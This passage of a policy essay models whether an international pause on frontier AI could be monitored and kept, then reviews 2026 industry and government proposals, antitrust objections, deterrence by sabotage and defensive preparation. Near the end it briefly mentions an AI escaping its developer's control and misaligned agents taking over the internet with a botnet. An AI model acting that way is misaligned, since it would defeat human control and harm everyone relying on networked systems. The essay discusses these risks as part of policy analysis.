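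The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A leader that paused alone would lose its lead after 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months would cut the chance of catastrophe to 7%. This estimate assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If the danger continues until both countries do, the chance of catastrophe is 79%.

To find out whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks away successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The numbers are all illustrative,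 and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change this if it catches a cheater while the other country still has time to respond. The other country then restarts its own research, and the cheater gets 1.0, as in an open race, instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying yields 2.5, so cheating is no longer the better choice once p reaches about 32%.

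The chance depends on how good the monitoring is and how long the other country has. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw).

For the chance of detecting a cheat before it catches up (p) to be at least 32%, the monthly detection rate (m) multiplied by the number of months the cheat needs to catch up (w) must be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032, or about 3% a month. Monitoring at that rate would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but the 32% risk of being caught within the first 12 is enough to make cheating a bad bet.

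Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept a level above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the countries have at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months to respond, which Gan calls the critical window. If they have less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers their payoffs by more than cooperation raises them.

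The time to respond shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

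The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement's benefits can't make up for its drawbacks. Changing one assumption at a time shifts this date substantially.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game's range ends |
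| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never |

By month 31.8, a cheater wouldn't have time to catch up before the planned restart at month 36. Gan's calculation therefore no longer applies, and cooperation doesn't fail at that point.

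Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan assumes that it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then gains more from the agreement, so it is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The countries also have to verify the safety research, but the research still helps if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

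### How far to trust the dates

Gan's game shows when cheating is worse on average than complying, but a government may want more protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart must also be believable. If a race is deadly enough, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the rival knows this. Gan's game uses milder risks than his scenario, but when he puts the scenario's 80% risk into the game, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth so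 little that it can hold only until month 0.1.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although the overtaken leader in his main scenario still finishes first. Even where cooperation can hold, it may not happen, because each country will advance if it expects the other to.

So 18.9 months is not a good estimate of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking response time is more believable, because it depends only on chips continuing to accumulate and a secret programme being able to use them. Gan suggests tightening the standard for detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the response time from shrinking, but companies would have to give up the new data centres they want for serving customers.

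The game describes countries, but it suggests why a voluntary pact among American companies would be difficult. A rival 47 days behind with equal computing power would catch up in about six weeks. By the same formula, the cost of monitoring would have to fall to about a fifth of Gan's main figure before an agreement could begin. But companies, unlike countries, have a government that can force them to accept inspectors and punish them for cheating.

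### What the steps taken in 2026 require

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gathered 1,171 signatures. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement asked for the option to slow down later but didn't commit the signers or their employers to anything.

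Two months later, Amodei borrowed the phrase for a plan with three steps. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

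Rivals quickly agreed with the least burdensome parts of the essay. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay. No company accepted a limit on its speed. Anthropic itself released new models on 28 September and 7 October, which broke no promise but shows that little had changed.

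On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter from AI Central, says the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and includes no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It adds that the signers were already doing most of what the accord calls for.

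The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither has promised to slow down. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026) quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the talks had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release.

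Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share through the channel. If they do, the channel could help with a later agreement, because a country that sees something alarming could ask about it before assuming its rival had cheated. But it would carry only what each side chose to reveal, so it can't replace inspection.

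Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The meeting produced no major breakthrough, and three days earlier Washington had announced new limits on China's access to chips. Those limits may lengthen America's lead and give it more time to respond to cheating, but they also make China less likely to see an agreement as fair.

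On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for Congress with five parts: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that the government could stop the development of a model too powerful to contain, and that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

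Counting chips would not show whether a company was obeying that waiting period, so the law would depend heavily on the evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Such a system would need an agreed way to measure how far an AI exceeds human abilities, and the companies would have reason to argue about every threshold.

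*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, points out that none of this had become law by early December. According to The Business Times, legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' large gains in the November elections.

### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

American companies that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under competition law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

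The plaintiffs rely on public statements, especially the same-day replies to Amodei's essay, and also cite the July statement by employees. They don't object to a company that slows down on its own. A court might well decide that praising an essay is not an agreement, particularly since nobody named a speed or a date. But a pact that met the conditions above would have to be specific, which would make it easier to challenge.

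Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, and the Court answered that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

This suspicion is reasonable because, in Gan's model of three laboratories, the shared rule that slows them down also maximises their joint profit, and the calculation leaves out customers. Companies could therefore agree to slow down for safety, profit or both, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

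Amodei had expected the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to permit them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. American law also generally lets competitors campaign together for such a rule.

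### Who would the rules hold back?

Critics say the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from newcomers. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has many customers or few, so a large company with one family of models can absorb the expense. Sacks argues the plan would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

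The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would be $200 million a year, twice the training budget of the $100 million company in the earlier example. The article also casts doubt on the independence of evaluators with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. AI Central suspects that the White House accord will become the basis for a law that the accord's signers would already satisfy.

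These critics are right that the companies would benefit, but the danger is still real. It is hard for lawmakers to lighten the burden of the rules without covering fewer developers. In his September essay, Amodei asked for regulation of all American frontier companies, and a law could exempt anyone who spends less than a certain amount on training. That would answer most of Sacks's complaint. But it would also leave out some of the developers who could make an unsafe release, since safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

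A related objection is that rules bind only companies that obey the law, while open models continue to spread. An American waiting period would not have delayed GLM-5.3. A single 90-day wait would use up at most half of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, and less if having less to copy slowed them down too. But the wait would apply to every new frontier model, so the delays could add up.

This objection is strongest against rules meant to stop criminals from getting a capability that others will soon publish. It is weaker against rules meant to stop a company from losing control of its own most advanced system, because the company with the strongest models can cause that kind of accident first and is also the easiest for its government to inspect.

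### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think states could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building.

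The advantage of this approach is that it requires no trust or signed agreement. It also targets the most visible part of AI development, because a huge data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. The threat would lower the value of cheating, which is 3.2 in Gan's game, so an agreement would need less monitoring.

But deterrence still requires each state to see what its rival is doing in time to respond. A state might miss a breakthrough in training methods, or mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance and start a war over it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and to build large data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger of escalation but not remove it.

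Sabotage is also of little use against open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, destroying the developer's data centre doesn't destroy the copies other people have downloaded. The threat of sabotage might deter a government from racing to build the most powerful system, but it doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who has already downloaded a weaker one.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

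Some experts would focus on defence instead. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner argues that as it gets cheaper to build a model with a given capability, preventing that capability's spread requires increasingly intrusive control. She would rather have governments and companies prepare for widespread access during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to almost everyone.

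This approach doesn't need rivals to agree, and much of the work is useful even if the feared attack never happens. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to the makers of widely used software. A hospital that installs the resulting software fixes is safer from anyone who would have exploited the flaws, whichever model they use.

Defence also has limits. It works best where someone can find and repair a weakness quickly, as in software. A specialised medical device may take far longer to fix than a browser, and no comparable repair exists for people exposed to a new poison. Defences against criminals may do little to contain a powerful AI system that escapes its developer's control. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

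AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months before open models match the cyber skills of the best closed ones. When repairs take longer than that, a joint delay would give defenders more time to finish them, which would help even if the capability eventually spreads.
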